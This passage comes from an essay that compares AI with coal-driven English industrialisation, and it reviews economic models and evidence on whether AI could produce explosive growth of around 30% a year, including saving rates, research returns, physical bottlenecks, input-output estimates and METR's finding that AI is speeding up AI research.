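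cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save. The cost is the price of enough computing hardware and electricity to do one person's work.

They put the human brain at 10¹⁵ calculations per second and assumed that AI software could be equally efficient. At the prices they used, the hardware would cost about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a rich country, would then be enough. If hardware lost 30% of its value each year, the required rate would be 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

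The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would make computing 16 times cheaper in a decade and more than cancel the difference.

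Robots are a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu left them out of the calculation but noted that an industrial robot system costs around $100,000. Adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%. Robots will probably get cheaper as factories make more of them, but the lower saving rate, calculated without robots, applies only to thinking.

The model's fastest growth also requires surprisingly little ordinary capital. It occurs when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, each of whom has about $6,400 of other equipment. The figures Erdil and Besiroglu use for the United States come to about $424,000 per worker. Some of this capital is houses and offices, which AI doesn't need, but it also includes factories and power stations. It is hard to believe that so many workers could share so little equipment and still produce what the formula implies.

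ParrotRobot partly answers this by arguing that machines are expensive largely because the people who make them must be paid. An MRI scanner can cost over a million dollars, and much of that pays for the skilled work of making specialized equipment in small numbers. If skilled labor were nearly free, the scanner would be much cheaper, and so would the machines that make its parts.

The researcher Damon Binder has tried to quantify this using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. His main result, presented in Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), is that an economy with free labor could double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. The estimate doesn't cover how likely we are to get such an economy.

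### AI that speeds up research

Trammell and Korinek distinguish between using AI to automate production and using it to automate research. They argue that automating production would almost certainly raise growth a great deal, provided machines can replace labor well enough, but that automating research alone might not.

The argument allows for some fixed resources, such as land and minerals. In the long run, growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income earned by inputs that investment cannot increase. Today that share is about 0.67, nearly all of it from labor. If AI replaced labor, only natural resources would be left, and they earn less than 5% of income. Dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.67 multiplies growth by about 13, so an economy that now grows at 2% a year would eventually grow at about 27%.

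Even if production were fully automated, growth would take generations to become explosive unless AI workers were cheap or technology improved faster. With the earlier figures for saving, wear and capital, and technological progress at its present rate, growth would start at about 4.5% a year and reach 10% after fifty years and 16% after a hundred.

AI could speed up technology by doing research. But ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so it takes more researchers to keep up the same pace. Using estimates for the US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 25%. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if ideas keep getting harder to find at this rate, automating research alone, with people still doing all other work, would not sustain rapid growth. If the population grew by 1%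 a year, long-run productivity growth would rise only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

AI could still cause a large temporary surge in growth. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has been doubling about every ten months. Research on computer chips and AI software has also had much higher returns than research in general. If that continued, automating this research could produce explosive growth even while people still did other work.

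The effect is much stronger if AI does both research and production. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the condition as

β + 0.32 > 1

β measures how much output rises when all accumulable inputs increase. If β is 1, doubling those inputs doubles output. The 0.32 comes from Bloom's estimate and measures the extra output from better technology when research effort grows. If the two add up to more than 1, which only requires β to exceed 0.68, doubling every input eventually more than doubles output. The larger output funds a still larger increase in inputs, and growth keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

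Other economists expect different speeds of growth. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), growth follows the expansion of computing power once AI can do all the essential work. In one scenario that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, AI automates everything within 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year. Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower acceleration, because tasks that are hard to automate hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

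### Do the models depend on exact numbers?

Samuel Hammond objected to these models in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to the first version of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. In the simplest growth model with only accumulable inputs, β is exactly 1. If β is even slightly lower, each extra machine adds a little less than the one before, and growth eventually fades. If it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond calls these "knife-edge" conditions and thinks the forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from them.

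Erdil and Besiroglu reply that β only needs to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If natural resources keep their present share of under 5%, β would be about 0.95. Growth would then still accelerate if the returns to research fell from 0.32 to just over 0.05.

A β slightly below one also matters less than Hammond suggests. Suppose β is 0.95, technology never improves, and the capital stock initially grows by 30% a year, net of the 5% that wears out annually. The stock is still growing by about 26% a year after it has increased tenfold, and by about 23% after it has increased a hundredfold. Growth does fade, as Hammond says it must, but the economy is transformed long before then, so the main difficulty is reaching 30% growth in the first place.

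Hammond's doubts about the 0.32 are more serious. He expects the returns to research to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, since each additional worker of any kind usually adds less than the one before. He also argues that what is true of one industry may not be true of the whole economy. A pizzeria might keep getting better at making pizza, but people will eventually want hamburgers, and the ideas that improved the pizza may not help with those.

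The estimate comes from an economy in which people did the research and their numbers grew slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to one where AI researchers might multiply many times over in a few years. They acknowledge that no one has tested the models under such conditions. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting.

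## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Coal removed some limits on England's growth but left others. With plenty of heat from coal, people still depended on muscle for motion. Once steam engines supplied motion, workers were the scarce input. If AI makes thinking plentiful, something else will become scarce, and growth will depend largely on how quickly people or machines can supply it.

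### The next limit

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, expect the next limit to be physical. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people could do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as construction. Output is

Y = (τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical production, I is intelligence, τ is the weight of physical production, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.6, which makes ρ negative. As I grows, I^ρ then shrinks toward zero, so output levels off at a fixed multiple of P. A school can improve its lesson plans only so far before it needs more teachers and classrooms.

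The ceiling stays fixed only if physical production does. Kording and Marinescu treat physical production as nearly fixed because the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while industrial robots took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. They also had no direct measurement of the elasticity of substitution, so they used the figure for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the true elasticity is above one, there is no ceiling. Their best evidence is the computer revolution, which added at most one percentage point to yearly growth at its peak, even though chips improved exponentially.

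Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect human labor to remain the limit on growth, because people improve slowly. Every task in their model is essential, so the scarcest one limits what the others can contribute. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The economy benefits mainly when machines take over new tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then.

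Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines improve at their historical pace in American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical estimates are shaky, too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated in each decade, and when they halve its answers, machines' lead over people in American business almost disappears.

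Restrepo considers what happens after AI can do all "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, without which the economy cannot keep growing. People might still do other work, such as arts and crafts. In the simplest case, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace its workers. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows as fast as Q. If AI also does the science, output grows faster than Q. With the returns to research that Erdil and Besiroglu use, computing growth of 20% a year would produce output growth of about 26%. There is no runaway explosion, because Restrepo assumes a growth rate for computing power and does not let extra output pay for extra computers. For manual work, Q also has to include energy, and the computers need machines to control, so a lot depends on how fast an economy could build all this.

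In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that speed from US government input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, then finds the mix of industries that could reproduce itself fastest if it reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, output doubles every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result.

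The ordinary economy in the earlier example, with capital worth three times its yearly output, would grow by only 28% a year even if it invested all its output. Binder's economy grows faster largely because it consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, with few consumer goods and services. Today's economy is very different and would take time to change. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, growing by 19% a year.

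Binder also measures physical output, not its value. If machines made goods almost free while people still paid human teachers and nurses, GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories. So Binder's claims about factories and Jones and Tonetti's claims about GDP could both be right.

Binder points out that workers could move from automated tasks to the ones that machines can't do. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to the claim that a few such tasks would stop growth early, provided that the displaced workers can learn to do them.

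### Thinking before manual work

Coal supplied heat for more than two centuries before it supplied much motion, and AI may likewise do most thinking before it does much manual work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this because AI can already learn how people do office work from their documents and notes, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what half a release would be worth. They suppose that AI takes over half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, and does it in unlimited amounts. Output then rises by a factor of

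(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that AI takes over and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula leaves all other work unchanged, so the people whom AI replaces produce nothing. The last column below relaxes this by supposing that they move to the remaining jobs and double the labor there.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they double the labor in other jobs |
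|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3 in their main results, and Kording and Marinescu use 0.6. If displaced workers moved to other work and the gain were spread over ten years, those values would add about 4% and 10% a year to growth, respectively. The boost would then end, because AI can make the output of a task unlimited only once.

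Davidson and Hadshar expect far more from this stage. They imagine AI watching manual workers through phones and sensors and telling them what to do. They guess that this would double each worker's output, that better management would triple it, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the total. They round the result to a tenfold increase. Over ten years that would mean growth of 26% a year, which is close to explosive growth, even without robots doing the manual work. But they base the first two figures on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average, and some of that lead comes from things advice cannot supply, such as better equipment. They make some allowance for this and call their paper a rough research note, but tenfold still looks too high.

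In Davidson and Hadshar's next stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. The two tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

Binder thinks robots would follow soon after AI that can do any remote job. Operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery, so the hardware has long been able to do skilled work under human control. AI could take over the controls. It could also help design better robots, and here the comparison with coal fails, because coal could not help people invent the steam engine. A delay of two centuries therefore seems very unlikely, although a delay of years would not be surprising, since someone still has to build the factories.

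### How much coal sped up growth

Wrigley described the pace of change between 1600 and 1850 as "more often measured than hectic", and the growth rates in his energy table support this. Coal energy grew by 1.9% a year over the table's three centuries, and by 2.9% a year from 1800–9 to 1850–9, when it increased fourfold. At 30% a year, that increase would have taken a little over five years.

The effect on the wider economy also took a long time to appear. Coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, but output growth did not approach 2% a year until the early nineteenth. Even then, most of the growth came from a larger population. Crafts's estimates imply that output per head rose by less than 0.4% a year between 1760 and 1831.

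The proportional increase in the growth rate may be a better guide than the rate itself. Total energy use in England and Wales grew by 0.7% a year between the 1560s and the 1700s, and by 2.6% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, almost four times as fast. The same proportional increase today would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 11%. That would be a very large change, but it is far short of 30%, and in England the increase took more than a century.

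Countries that industrialized later grew much faster. Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, and China for three decades after 1980, grew by nearly 10% a year. They could adopt machines and methods that other countries had spent generations developing, so England's slow pace partly reflects how long it took to invent them. Binder's automated economy would have the same advantage, because it needs only copies of existing factories. Still, Japan and China reached only about a third of the 30% rate, even with very high investment and millions of people leaving farms for factories. The historical record therefore supports a lasting change in the pace of growth, but the case for 30% has to rest on the ways AI differs from coal.

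### An input that people can manufacture

Miners had to dig every ton of coal, and people could burn it only once. But a trained AI model does not wear out with use, and its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to run them on. AI also gets cheaper, whereas coal only held its price while charcoal became more expensive. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell a thousandfold in the three years to late 2024, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write).

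They expect AI to use more energy in total as it gets cheaper, as the economist William Stanley Jevons argued of coal in 1865. Watt's engine needed less coal for each job, which made steam worthwhile in industries that had never used it, and England's coal consumption rose sharply.

AI can also help to improve itself. Coal had a weak version of this, since coal-fired steam pumps drained coal mines, but a ton of coal in 1850 gave about as much heat as a ton in 1600. AI that does research can make the next AI more capable as well as more plentiful. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to bring faster growth than coal did.

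AI needs chips, electricity, and land for data centers and power plants, so it extends the mineral economy rather than replacing it. Litowitz and colleagues put AI's share of American electricity at 1.6% in 2024 and, at the high end of projections, 7.2% in 2028. If that growth of about 50% a year continued, AI would need as much electricity by about 2035 as the whole country now generates. Computing can keep growing at that pace only if people build power plants very quickly or chips become much more energy-efficient.

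Fuel is a constraint too. Binder expects an automated economy to exhaust cheap oil after growing severalfold, and expects climate damage to limit the use of coal and gas before they run out. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Solar power would make the economy depend on each year's sunlight again, as the organic economy did, but the limit on its energy supply would be far higher. A typical panel turns about 20% of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, whereas Wrigley assumed that plants capture 0.35%.

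### Whether thinking is still scarce

AI research should be one of the first fields where human thinking stops limiting progress, since researchers do nearly all of it on computers. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

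This finding is significant but uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, is more cautious, arguing that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because other work and computing power become the limit. If researchers spent half their time on work that AI could not speed up, even instant coding would at most double their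 output. Jones and Tonetti describe the same problem for the whole economy.

Either thinking is still scarce in the wider economy or something else is limiting output. The computing power of the world's AI chips has recently more than doubled each year, while world output has grown by about 3% a year. In Restrepo's model, output grows at least as fast as computing power once AI can do all the essential work, so the economy is still far from that point. In early nineteenth-century England, coal use and output grew at much closer rates, 2.9% and roughly 2% a year.

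Jones and Tonetti's figures show that the labor share in American business fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, and most of the fall came too early for AI to be the reason. The figures also do not isolate AI's supply chain, which is what ParrotRobot wanted to measure. Growth could speed up even if the labor share held steady, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's central forecast, at about 64%. In that forecast, automating new tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, but the share paid for tasks already automated falls as machines get better at them, and the two effects roughly cancel out.
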